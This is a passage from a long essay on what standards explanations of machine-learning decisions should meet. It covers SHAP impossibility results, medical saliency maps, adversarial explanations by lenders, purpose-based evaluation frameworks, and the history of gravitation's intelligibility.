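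This answer doesn't fit well with Zerilli's own purpose. He says that if a tool linked a prisoner's Hispanic heritage to high criminality, knowing this would be enough to challenge the legality of its decision. But if the tool never used heritage as an input, the prisoner would be challenging something it hadn't done, and its owner could refute her by listing the inputs. She might have a good case that the tool's use of criminal history disadvantages Hispanic prisoners, but that would be a different case. To judge whether a decision was justified, people often need to know which inputs the model used, even if they don't need to know the steps in between. Zerilli's reasons therefore support leaving out the steps much more than they support naming the wrong inputs.

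His standard is lenient, but it mostly doesn't depend on what current methods can do, because he bases it on how people justify decisions to one another. He does appeal to feasibility when he says it isn't reasonable to expect neural networks to give as much detail as simpler systems did. He also accepts that existing methods can fail his standard. If many features contribute about equally to a decision, a short list of them won't predict the output, and a list long enough to predict it may be too long to understand.

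*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, warns that explanations designed only to be faithful to the model may be unusable, and that explanations designed only for people may have little to do with what the model did.

### The defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine

Doctors have a practical reason to accept approximate explanations if these help them treat patients. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that explanations can do this without replicating a system's reasoning, by helping doctors predict what the system will do, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions. They don't claim that explanations solve the whole problem of opaque medical AI.

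Their best evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with help from an AI system. Radiologists who also saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the system's predictions. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. But in the experiments that Páez reports, explanations helped people's predictions little or not at all.

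Hatherley and colleagues also list evidence against their position:

- Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that people reported similar trust in a system when its explanations were placebos that contained no real information.
- Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found that explanations may fail to reveal when a model relies on a spurious correlation.
- Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking for oneself, and sometimes increased it.
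- Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that people and AI systems sometimes did worse together with explanations than without them.

In a user study, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people's readiness to trust systems that seem transparent makes them vulnerable to deceptive explanations, even when the explanations follow the field's best practice.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations can also be biased and make people overconfident, and that designers can reduce the risks. For instance, a system could make doctors wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgement, before it shows them its recommendation. It could also show several explanations instead of one. These are reasonable precautions, but a hospital would still have to test whether they work with its own system and staff.

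The mixed results may partly reflect differences between tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI system helped people classify texts. Explanations improved people's decisions about whether hotel reviews were deceptive. When people had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, nearly all the explanations added little to what they could work out themselves. A good result with X-rays is therefore weak evidence about other medical tasks, where doctors may already know what an explanation would contain.

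Better decisions also don't show that an explanation is true. A saliency map might help a radiologist by drawing her eye to a lesion, even if the network based its prediction on something else in the image. If such maps reliably improved diagnoses, the hospital would have good reason to keep using them. But the radiologist would be wrong to tell a patient that the network flagged the image because of the lesion, and she might trust the network too much on the next image.

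One claim for explanations is that they help doctors justify their decisions. Hatherley and colleagues point out that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. They imagine a manager who rejects an upgrade, citing a lack of money, when he is really worried about his own role. The lack of money is still a good reason to reject it. But they acknowledge that his answer is a poor guide for his colleagues, because he would still refuse if they found the money. A patient or loan applicant who acts on an explanation that doesn't match the model could be disappointed in the same way.

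## Feasibility and the comparison with human explanations

Approximate explanations sometimes fail the people who need them, and for the largest networks nobody may know how to produce better ones. One response is to lower the standard, since it seems unfair to demand what nobody can deliver. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible.
2. Nobody can fully explain a large neural network.
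3. So nobody has a duty to fully explain one.
4. So anyone who uses such a network should have to give only the explanations that are possible for it.

The first premise is that "ought implies can", a principle philosophers usually trace to Kant. It is hard to deny, but it applies only to duties. We don't call a machine that runs for a very long time a perpetual motion machine just because nobody can build a real one. If the argument works, it can reduce what a bank owes an applicant, but it can't change what counts as an explanation.

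### What nobody can do

The second premise could mean that today's popular methods fail, that a whole class of methods provably fails, or that no possible method could succeed.

The failure of popular methods shows little about what is possible. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, grants that no tool yet truly explains black-box algorithms but denies that this is enough reason to think the task impossible. A proof that a class of methods fails is better evidence, but it supports that conclusion only if no method outside the class would do better.

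Durán and Jongsma, whom Buijsman discusses, argue that before we can trust a tool's explanation of a black box, we need an explanation of the tool, and that the same problem then arises for that explanation. Buijsman replies that most explanation tools are not black boxes themselves, and that some of their outputs, such as counterfactuals, correctly describe part of a model's behaviour.

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that explanations can't grow along with models because people can take in only so much information. If one page has to cover a billion weights instead of a million, it must compress them a thousand times as much. Sarkar expects a crisis in which people want far more explanation than they can get.

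But missing detail matters only if it would have changed the answer to somebody's question. Sarkar himself points out that physicists describe flowing water with equations that ignore its molecules. Those equations are the same length for a lake as for a bathtub, although the lake contains far more molecules. Similarly, the explanation "the model never reads postcodes" is as short for a large model as for a small one. Nobody knows how much of a large network's behaviour people could summarise this way, so Sarkar's argument does not prove the second premise.

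Rudin's argument about unavoidable error shows that no account of a complicated model can be both complete and simple enough to grasp, so the feasibility argument is a good reason not to demand one. But the applicant, the engineer and the regulator each want something much narrower, and the feasibility argument does not excuse the bank from providing it.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

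Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give the proof that Oh cites against SHAP. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

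SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

Suppose three lenders score applicants on income alone. Each gives a score of 40 to an applicant who earns 35,000 and 60 to the baseline applicant, who earns 45,000. Because income is the only feature, completeness fixes its attribution at 40 − 60 = −20 in each case.

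| Lender | How the score changes as income rises | Score at 36 | Score at 45 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises by 2 per thousand throughout | 42 | 60 | −20 |
| B | Falls by 2 per thousand from 33 to 37, then rises by 3 | 38 | 60 | −20 |
| C | Stays the same from 33 to 37, then rises by 2.5 per thousand | 40 | 60 | −20 |

A small pay rise would help the applicant with lender A, hurt her with lender B and make no difference with lender C. Nobody could tell from the −20 which lender she is dealing with.

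Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any such method if the models are rich enough, as neural networks typically are, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood we are asking about. For any two ways an output might respond to small changes in a feature, there are two models, one responding in each way, that get the same attribution.

Suppose we use the attribution to guess whether a model's output rises or falls. Let *p* be our chance of being right about the hardest model whose output rises, and *q* our chance of being right about the hardest one whose output falls. By the theorem, *p* + *q* can't exceed 1. We can reach 1 without the attribution, by tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or always guessing "rising" (1 + 0).

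This result covers the worst case, and real networks might be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to guess whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was especially sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image results are weaker evidence because they treated single pixels as features, whereas people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap.

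Methods outside the class can avoid the theorem's limit. The gradient, for example, measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. At an income of 35, it is +2 for lender A, −2 for lender B and 0 for lender C. But it would still mislead an applicant to lender B who was about to get a large pay rise, since her score would be 60 at an income of 45.

Running the model at the income in question avoids this problem too. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random queries will reveal whether an output is sensitive to a feature, provided the output can't change faster than some known rate. If a change of up to 5% in a feature can move the output by 1%, and the output never changes faster than the feature, their formula gives five queries a 1 − 0.6⁵ chance, or 92%, of detecting that sensitivity. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features vary together.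 For ten features, they estimate that a success rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

The theorem shows that a popular class of methods can't reliably answer certain questions, but the same paper describes a way to answer them. If a regulator lowered a requirement because SHAP couldn't meet it, the bank would be excused from a duty it could have met by running its own model.

### Guarantees for models that need no explaining

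Von Luxburg, who helped develop the view that explanations are statistics, made a broader argument at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. According to Jessica, a blogger who heard her speak, she claimed that explanation methods come with useful guarantees mainly in simple cases, where people hardly need them.

Her example was the generalized additive model, which adds up a separate function of each feature. SHAP provably recovers those functions, but anyone could have understood such a model by plotting them. If features interact, an extended version of SHAP adds terms for pairs of features, then for groups of three, and so on. Its description of the model becomes exact when it includes terms for the largest groups of features that interact. With 20 features, that takes 1,350 terms if the model combines up to three at a time, and more than a million if it combines all of them.

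Von Luxburg and her group later proved a more general result. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything about a model beyond the output it explains. Their test has four steps:

1. Start with every function that the model might be, given what we already know about it.
2. Keep the functions that give this applicant the output she actually got.
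3. Of those, keep the functions for which the explanation would also be correct.
4. Call the explanation informative if the set left after step 3 is less complex than the set left after step 2.

They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. They draw *n* inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the set that best matches the labels. The average match over many draws is the Rademacher complexity, E[max *f* (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ)], where σᵢ is the label of *x*ᵢ. If a set fits random labels as well after we receive the explanation as before, we have learned nothing useful from the explanation about how the model treats other people.

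| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slope is limited and can't change quickly |
| SHAP scores | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| A rule that gives the right decision for most people it covers | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
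| A change that reverses the decision | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth, or no smaller change would reverse the decision |

SHAP fails on deep trees because a deep tree can treat a few people in any way by putting each of them in their own tiny region. Those regions can be too small to affect our applicant's SHAP scores.

The paper's title claims more than these results support. Smallest possible changes and rules without exceptions are informative even about very complex models, because they describe a whole region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues note that, in practice, counterfactual software finds a nearby change but does not guarantee that it is the smallest.

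An explanation can also fail this test and still be useful. "With savings of 50, you would have got the loan" is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, since it gives the model's decision for only one more input. But that may be the only other input the applicant cares about. Günther and colleagues consider the objection that a local explanation should concern only one decision. They reply that they want to judge whole algorithms, and that these algorithms examine the model's behaviour on other inputs anyway. This is a good reason for an auditor to adopt their test, but a weaker one for the applicant.

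They believe that explaining arbitrarily complex functions one point at a time is bound to fail, but their proofs cover only particular methods and sets of functions. They also say a developer could avoid this failure by disclosing a limit on how quickly the model's output and slope can change, or by stating how far from the applicant the same explanation remains roughly valid. They don't yet measure how much an explanation reveals, so one that counts as informative may still reveal very little.

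### When the explainer has something to gain

In her talk, von Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings from adversarial ones. An engineer looking for faults in her own model is in a cooperative setting, because she both provides the explanation and wants it to be accurate. A bank that refuses a loan is in an adversarial one, because it has little reason to reveal what drove the decision. Applicants could use that information to make the smallest change that gets them approved.

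The bank can hide its reason for refusing a loan without lying. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that no post-hoc explanation is uniquely correct, so a provider can choose one that nobody can contest. In the earlier loan example, the Shapley values attributed most of the refusal to savings when calculated with one baseline applicant, and none of it when calculated with another. A bank that didn't want to discuss savings could choose the second baseline and still do the arithmetic correctly.

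A method-based standard is riskier in an adversarial setting. If a regulator accepts the output of any established method, a bank can run several and submit the most convenient result. The remedies that Günther and colleagues propose also depend on the developer's disclosures, which somebody would have to verify. They cite earlier work by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showing that auditing explanations afterwards is hard.

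The mathematical results on uninformative explanations apply equally in cooperative settings, such as when an engineer is trying to be honest with herself. But she can run the model as often as she likes, while the applicant usually sees one decision and one letter.

### Declining to use the model

Even if nobody could explain a particular network, the fourth step of the feasibility argument wouldn't follow. A rule that banks must explain any model they use to refuse loans doesn't require the impossible, because a bank can comply by using a model it can explain, or none. Similarly, if a company can't show that a drug is safe, we don't lower the safety standard to whatever the company can show.

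In 2018 the UK House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said that a system that could substantially affect someone's life should not go into use unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It added that for neural networks this might mean waiting until alternatives were available.

Rudin, who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, suggests a rule that would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs as well. This takes feasibility into account without relaxing what counts as an explanation, since the rule doesn't apply where no such model exists. Her evidence that such models often exist comes from structured data, and includes a three-rule model that matched COMPAS. She also argues that if many different models fit the same data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is interpretable.

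Others have built such models for medicine. Sarkar mentions Caruana's work on hospital readmission and a scoring system by Ustun and Rudin that screens for sleep apnoea. But he doubts that careful design can always produce an interpretable model.

That doubt applies most clearly to language models. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables in which each column already means something, such as a person's age. A language model works on sequences of words, where each word's contribution depends on the words around it. The success of three rules about age and past crimes is no evidence that a short set of rules could summarise a medical record. Her proposal still applies to much of what companies might use language models for, because a bank doesn't need one to score loan applications.

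Giving up a more accurate model also means accepting more errors. Suppose a hospital's network finds 95 of every 100 tumours and the best interpretable model finds 90. If the hospital switches, it will miss five more. It may reasonably keep the network and accept poorer explanations, but its reason would be to avoid missing those tumours, not that better explanations were impossible. In other settings, keeping the more accurate model brings little benefit, but poorer explanations also do little harm. Sarkar cites interviews and diary studies in which people rarely wanted explanations from media recommenders or search suggestions, and he points out that explanations cost money to develop and run.

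### Whether people meet the standard

Zerilli's comparison between machines and the officials they replace belongs to a wider argument that critics hold AI to a double standard.

When people give reasons for a decision, they don't describe what happened in their brains, and they are often wrong about their motives. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant and sincerely cite her credit history. Judges have to give reasons, but appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was believable. If a few sentences are enough from people in these positions, the argument goes, it is unrealistic to demand a machine's internal workings. A car insurer could instead tell a customer how much her age and night driving counted against her, or that she would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

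People who defend this view think that the standard should depend on the stakes, whoever or whatever makes the decision, so the rules for AI need not always be lenient. They answer the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people by saying that one supreme court ruling can too. They would probably accept stricter rules for machines if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

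Buijsman discusses a similar argument that Alex London makes about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure how lithium stabilises mood. London concludes that we should judge algorithms, like drugs, by whether they work. Buijsman replies that a doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, for instance because it helped similar patients in trials. A diagnostic system helps the doctor make such decisions or replaces her, so we should compare it with the doctor rather than with the drug.

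Buijsman adds that reasons are especially useful when people disagree. If two doctors reach different diagnoses from the same symptoms, each can ask how the other got there. But if a system only lists the symptoms it used, and a doctor who used the same ones disagrees with its diagnosis, the list won't help her decide whether she or the system is wrong.

The evidence that people explain themselves badly also makes human explanations a poor model to copy. In 1978 Langer and colleagues found that people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person said "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason. If empty reasons satisfy people, their satisfaction can't show that an explanation is adequate. Holding AI models and people to the same standard doesn't settle how high that standard should be, because a regulator could also do so by demanding more from officials.

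People and models also differ in what we can do about their opacity. A bank may be able to use a model whose workings it can read, which it can't do with a loan officer. It can also submit the same application to a model a thousand times with different postcodes, whereas an officer would notice the repetition and might change her behaviour. Sarkar doubts that access to a network's workings gives us much advantage, because knowing every part of a system doesn't always let us predict or explain what the whole will do. But the postcode test doesn't require anyone to understand the network. If we should ask of each decision-maker only what is possible, we can often ask more of a machine than of a person.

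The comparison with human explanations gives regulators a reason not to require a description of a machine's inner steps merely because the decision-maker is a machine. That reason doesn't depend on what LIME or SHAP can deliver, so neither does a lenient rule based on it. But the comparison doesn't excuse giving false reasons, since we wouldn't accept a letter from a loan officer who cited a postcode she had never looked at.

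An officer who refused an applicant because of her clothes but sincerely blamed her credit history hasn't explained the refusal. A machine's output that gave the wrong reason for a decision wouldn't explain it either, even if the law treated the two cases alike.

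## Criteria taken from what the explanation is for

An applicant, an engineer and a regulator use an explanation of a bank's loan model for different purposes, and each purpose can provide a standard. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it helps the recipient do what she needs to do. The standard doesn't depend on current methods, because an applicant has to spot errors in her file whether or not any software can help her.

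However, anything that does the job meets such a standard, and it may not be an explanation.

| Purpose | Sign of success | What else might do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The engineer finds and repairs more faults | A large set of difficult test cases |
| Contesting a decision | The applicant gets a mistaken refusal reversed | A second review by an officer who reads the file |
| Safe reliance | The doctor follows good advice and overrules bad advice | An accurate estimate of how likely the advice is to be wrong |
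| Scientific insight | The scientist correctly predicts the result of a new experiment | Perhaps nothing, since she wants to know how something works |

Criteria based on purpose depend on how finely the purposes are divided. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who need explanations into developers, operators, validators and subjects, and gives each group a goal. For subjects, such as patients and customers, the goal is to "understand, contest, or build trust in" decisions. These are three separate purposes, and each needs a different test. For example, if an application is wrongly refused, an explanation that builds the applicant's trust in the decision makes them less likely to contest it.

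### Krishnan's argument against interpretability as a goal

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that researchers should stop treating interpretability as a goal. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises her reasons: the notion is not intuitively clear or easy to implement, and people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy. Making it the goal confuses one possible solution with the problem, and may lead researchers to overlook better solutions.

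A regulator who worries that a bank's lending model treats women unfairly can compare how often it refuses men and women who would have repaid, without knowing how it works. Reading the model might not settle the matter. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a model can be unfair without using a sensitive attribute such as sex, because harmless-looking inputs may carry the same information. Seeing how an interpretable model uses those inputs isn't enough to certify that it is fair.

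Outsiders can detect bias in a model without examining its internals. Obermeyer and colleagues did so with a proprietary healthcare algorithm applied to millions of Americans every year, finding that it was biased against Black patients. *Machine learning in medicine* still uses the case to defend interpretability, arguing that the team needed large, detailed data sets and some ingenuity, and that seeing the algorithm's reasoning would have made the work much easier.

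A more serious difficulty for Krishnan is that we can only measure problems we have thought of. As *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes, bias and fairness metrics always concern known attributes. If the bank's model penalises people who apply at night, comparing men and women will not reveal it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, base their case for interpretability on this kind of gap. They think we need explanations when we cannot fully state what we want from a system, and so cannot test for it. In their view, nobody needs an explanation if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied and tested the system enough to trust it.

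This reply identifies a use for explanations that metrics can't serve, but it doesn't show that current explanations serve it. Adebayo and colleagues found that they can fail to reveal a spurious correlation. We could test a method by planting a fault in a model and checking whether people who don't know what to look for find it more often with the explanation than without. A weaker form of Krishnan's argument therefore survives, in which explanations sometimes have no substitute but must still be shown to help achieve some other goal.

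### Understanding as success in using a system

Páez would also give up explanation as the goal, but he would replace it with understanding. He denies that anyone can give a true explanation of a neural network's output, and he argues that we should not insist on a concept "that cannot perform its desired function".

Whether that is a good reason depends on what the concept is for. A concept that no method can ever satisfy is useless for choosing between methods. But it can still help us judge whether the bank has explained its refusal, because we can use it to conclude that the bank has not.

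In an earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez recommends understanding partly because it lets us relax the requirement of truth, which he says many machine learning models make impossible to fulfil. That reason depends on what methods can do, but he has others that don't. Students of a science are supposed to become experts and master its best explanations, but nobody expects a parole officer to become a computer scientist, so an account of a model has to suit the person using it. Whether she trusts the model enough to act on its output depends on her goals, resources and attitude to risk, as well as on what she knows about it.

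Páez counts people as understanding a system if they can use what they know about it. They might predict what it would do with a different input, repair it, improve it, profit from it or game it. Other people can observe these successes, so they can test whether someone understands without guessing at her thoughts. A simplified model of the system can provide understanding even if it is partly false, as long as it is "true enough", a phrase Páez takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

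Asking whether an explanation is true enough partly restates the original question of how accurate it has to be. The answer still depends on the task, as it did for the surrogate that was good enough for a manager forecasting approvals but not for an applicant.

We also need to know which successes count. A doctor can do well with a reliable system by always following its advice, without understanding anything about it. Páez himself held in 2019 that knowing a system only as a tool falls short of what explainable AI is for. He could require the doctor to say what the system would have advised if the patient had been different, but this comes close to applying Woodward's condition on explanations to a person instead of a statement.

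His proposal does move the test from the explanation to the person who receives it. We can find out what people can do with a heatmap without first deciding whether it counts as an explanation. But if the task determines how true an explanation must be and which successes count, a researcher has to specify the task before testing anything.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

Jessica Hullman, who blogged about von Luxburg's talk, argues in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that anyone who proposes a new method must say which task it improves. They must also model how people will use the explanation, to show why those people should perform better.

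In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun describe a task as a decision, with a list of possible actions, a list of possible states of the world, and a score for each action in each state. They also need data on how often each state occurs with each piece of information. They can then calculate how well a perfect reasoner would do and compare people's performance with that.

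For example, suppose 60% of a bank's applicants would repay a loan. A loan officer scores one point for approving someone who would repay or refusing someone who wouldn't. These figures are invented:

| Who decides | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| A perfect reasoner who knows only that 60% repay, and so approves everyone | 60% |
| Officers who see the file and the model's prediction | 70% |
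| Officers who also see an explanation | 73% |
| A perfect reasoner who sees the file | 80% |

The framework has three measures of value:

- The theoretic value is what a perfect reasoner gains from the file, here 80 − 60 = 20 points.
- The human-complementary value is what the file could still add to the officers' unaided decisions, here 80 − 70 = 10 points.
- The behavioural value is what officers actually gain when they receive the explanation, here 73 − 70 = 3 points. Researchers estimate it by giving the explanation to officers chosen at random.

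The explanation therefore produced a gain of 3 points out of a possible 10. We need to know the possible gain to interpret the actual one, because if the file contained almost nothing the officers had missed, a gain near zero would reflect the task rather than the method.

If the question is about the applicant, the perfect reasoner in this example would gain nothing from the explanation, because the software computes it from the file and the prediction, and she already has both. An explanation can help with such questions only by drawing people's attention to something they would otherwise overlook, so its value depends on who reads it. Someone asking about the model itself may learn something new, because the file doesn't contain the model.

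The team's reanalysis of the experiment on deceptive hotel reviews shows why the comparison group matters. LIME heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over no explanation (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Because the intervals overlap, much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with which words LIME highlighted. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. Without the random heatmaps, a researcher would have credited LIME with all 10 points.

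They also tried the framework on sparse autoencoders. A language model, standing in for human judges, had to decide whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Its accuracy didn't improve when it was shown the one or two most important components, but rose by 4 points when it was shown five. The calculations indicated that three components held nearly all the useful information, so the judge was failing to use information it had. Human judges might have used it better or worse.

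A score leaves out whatever the researchers didn't think to include. One commenter on Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. If she learns that the reason is the department's mistreatment of women, she might enrol in protest and end up with more regret. The commenter thought she should still hear the reason. Hullman agreed that a fuller account would have to cover cases where the researchers have specified the decision wrongly. Similarly, a bank may owe an applicant its reasons even if they don't help her make better decisions.

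### Judging interpretability by the actions it supports

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to judge research on deep networks in a similar way. They call work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions, outside interpretability research, that they would not have made otherwise. They grade work on how precisely it describes the action and how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. A paper that says its findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both. They give a high score to work that finds where a network stores a fact and uses that knowledge to edit the fact successfully.

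Their most demanding requirement is that a method based on a model's internals should beat other ways of doing the same task. They object that researchers grade interpretability methods "on a curve" by comparing them only with one another. An engineer who wants a language model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, can also reword its instructions or train it further, and sparse autoencoders have not always beaten those options. In a more successful case, researchers estimated how each demonstration in a robot's training data affected its performance, removed the harmful ones, and matched or beat the best existing results with 33% of the data.

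Orgad and colleagues keep faithfulness as a criterion. If researchers claim to have found the component that compares two numbers in a sorting procedure, they should be able to change it so that the model swaps two particular items and leaves everything else alone. A successful intervention is better evidence for the claim than a plausible label for the component.

The computer scientist David Bau defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want to track usefulness across the field, not demand it of every paper. This leaves room for pure science, but it also means that no single project fails their standard just because it hasn't been useful yet.

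### An experiment in which explanations made decisions worse

In a post on AIhub, Chen and Talwalkar report that explanations made people more confident but their decisions worse. The claim is based on *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which is about people who match documents, such as conference organisers looking for a suitable reviewer for each paper. Software gives each candidate a similarity score, but 20% of organisers in an earlier survey had found the scores of little or no use.

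Kim and colleagues used an easier task as a stand-in. Each participant read a short summary and had up to three minutes to decide which of three news articles it came from. They also saw a language model's score for how similar each article was to the summary. There were 4 easy questions and 12 hard ones. In the hard ones, the articles covered the same subject and differed only in details. The highest-scoring article was the correct answer to every easy question but to only a third of the hard ones, which is no better than guessing.

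The researchers recruited 275 people online, excluded four who failed attention checks, and randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group saw only the scores. The others also saw highlighted text, chosen by SHAP, by a program that summarises articles, or by one of two methods the team designed for the task. The better of these two highlighted the sentences in each article closest in meaning to those in the summary.

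On the hard questions, people who saw only the scores were right 46.6% of the time, compared with 35.2% for those given SHAP and 36.7% for those given the summarising program. Those given the better of the team's own methods were right 58.6% of the time, and they took about 33 seconds per question instead of 42. All these differences in accuracy were statistically significant. On the easy questions, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

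SHAP probably did harm because it highlighted the words that affected the model's score, while participants needed the details that distinguished one article from another. In an example about a volcano in Chile, the deciding detail was that rivers had risen, but SHAP did not visibly highlight it. The researchers had chosen SHAP over two other attribution methods because its scores looked least like random ones, but this check on its output did not predict whether it would help.

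The evidence on confidence is weaker than the post suggests. When asked whether the highlights were helpful, most people in all four groups that saw them said yes. The group without highlights could not answer that question, and the researchers did not report how sure participants were of their answers. The study therefore shows that people valued explanations that made them less accurate, but it does not show that the explanations made them more confident.

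It also tested SHAP on questions that the model usually got wrong, where SHAP was most likely to mislead. With a better model, following the highlights might have done less harm. But Chen and Talwalkar describe a second study with professional fraud analysts and real transactions, in which the analysts made no better decisions with LIME, SHAP or a third method, Tree Interpreter, than with the model's prediction alone.

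The method that helped most with the articles compared the documents directly, without explaining the model. If the purpose is to match documents, it is the best of the methods tested, and Krishnan would have no reason to regret that nobody learned how the scores came about.

### Choosing the purpose to suit the method

The main objection to basing the standard on a purpose is that people can choose the purpose to suit their method. A researcher with heatmap software can try one task after another until the heatmaps help. If she tries 20 tasks on which they make no difference, and accepts any result significant at the 5% level, she has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one apparent success.

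She can also do this with real effects. Heatmaps did help people recognise deceptive reviews, so she could report that result and leave out the experiments on sentiment, where explanations barely helped. Her report would be true, but the streetlight effect would now apply to the choice of task instead of the definition of an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* makes the related criticism that calls for practical results leave the choice of task "underspecified".

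The document study is also somewhat suspect, because the same team designed the task and the winning methods. The hard questions depended on small details in the articles, which those methods were built to find.

The safeguard is to choose the task and the measure before the method. Chen and Talwalkar propose that researchers first define a use case with the help of people who do that work, then select the methods to compare, including some that are not explanations, and only then test them on users. Orgad and colleagues also begin their checklist with a specific problem and an audience. The theoretic value in Hullman's framework depends only on the task, so researchers can calculate it before they have any explanation to test.

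Registering the plan in public makes it harder to change the measure later. Kim and colleagues registered theirs, committing to compare accuracy on the hard questions and to correct for multiple comparisons. This doesn't remove the suspicion about who designed the task, but it does rule out that they searched through many measures for one on which SHAP did badly.

Sometimes nobody knows the right measure in advance. A bank, for example, may not know whether it loses twice as much from a bad loan as it gains from a good one, or five times as much. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest calculating the value of an explanation under a range of scoring rules. If one explanation carries more useful information than another under all of them, the ranking does not depend on which rule is chosen.

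None of this ensures that the purpose is good. A bank could announce in advance that its explanations are meant to reduce complaints, measure complaints honestly, and succeed by sending applicants soothing but uninformative letters. The applicants would have chosen a different purpose, so they should have a say in setting the bank's.

Researchers also often test on a stand-in for the real task, as interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind do with their "proxy tasks". Matching summaries to news articles is useful evidence about choosing reviewers only if the two jobs are difficult in the same way. To find out whether they are, someone would have to repeat the experiment with conference organisers and real papers.

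## Revising criteria as methods develop

Researchers who choose a measure before a method can't pick the measure that makes their method look good. But they need to know at the start what a good explanation would look like, and scientists have often been wrong about that. Sometimes they found out only because a new theory or instrument succeeded in a way their criteria ruled out. This suggests that researchers should use criteria to judge methods, and use what they learn from the methods to revise the criteria. But someone who lowers a standard because she failed to meet it can claim to be doing the same thing.

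### How gravity became intelligible

Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, gives the force with which any two bodies attract each other. It doesn't explain how the force crosses the empty space between them. Many of Newton's contemporaries believed that one body could move another only by touching it or by pushing on something that touched it. Christiaan Huygens accepted that the law described the motions of the planets, but found attraction across empty space unintelligible and tried to explain weight as the effect of swirling matter instead. Newton himself called unaided action at a distance an absurdity.

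Over the next century, physicists got used to forces that act at a distance and began using them to explain electricity and magnetism. In 1847 Hermann von Helmholtz wrote that nature would be completely intelligible only if physicists could reduce its phenomena to attractive and repulsive forces of this kind. Other theories were now judged by whether they used the kind of force that had once made Newton's theory suspect. Later physicists, following Maxwell, went back to influences that pass from point to point.

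De Regt and Dieks argue in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003) that whether a theory counts as intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. In his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt returns to the case of gravitation and proposes that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see what typically follows from it without exact calculation. For example, a physicist trained on Newton's law can tell at once that the sun's pull is weaker on a planet further away. This ability comes with practice, so one generation can have it when an earlier one did not.

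Getting used to heatmaps wouldn't be enough to make them good explanations, because de Regt doesn't let every criterion vary. He still requires an explanation to be consistent and fit the evidence, though scientists may weigh these values differently in particular cases. Physicists gave up a demand about the form of an explanation, that it must involve contact, when they adopted a theory that made better predictions. This history doesn't justify a surrogate model that attributes a decision to an applicant's postcode when the bank's model doesn't use postcodes.

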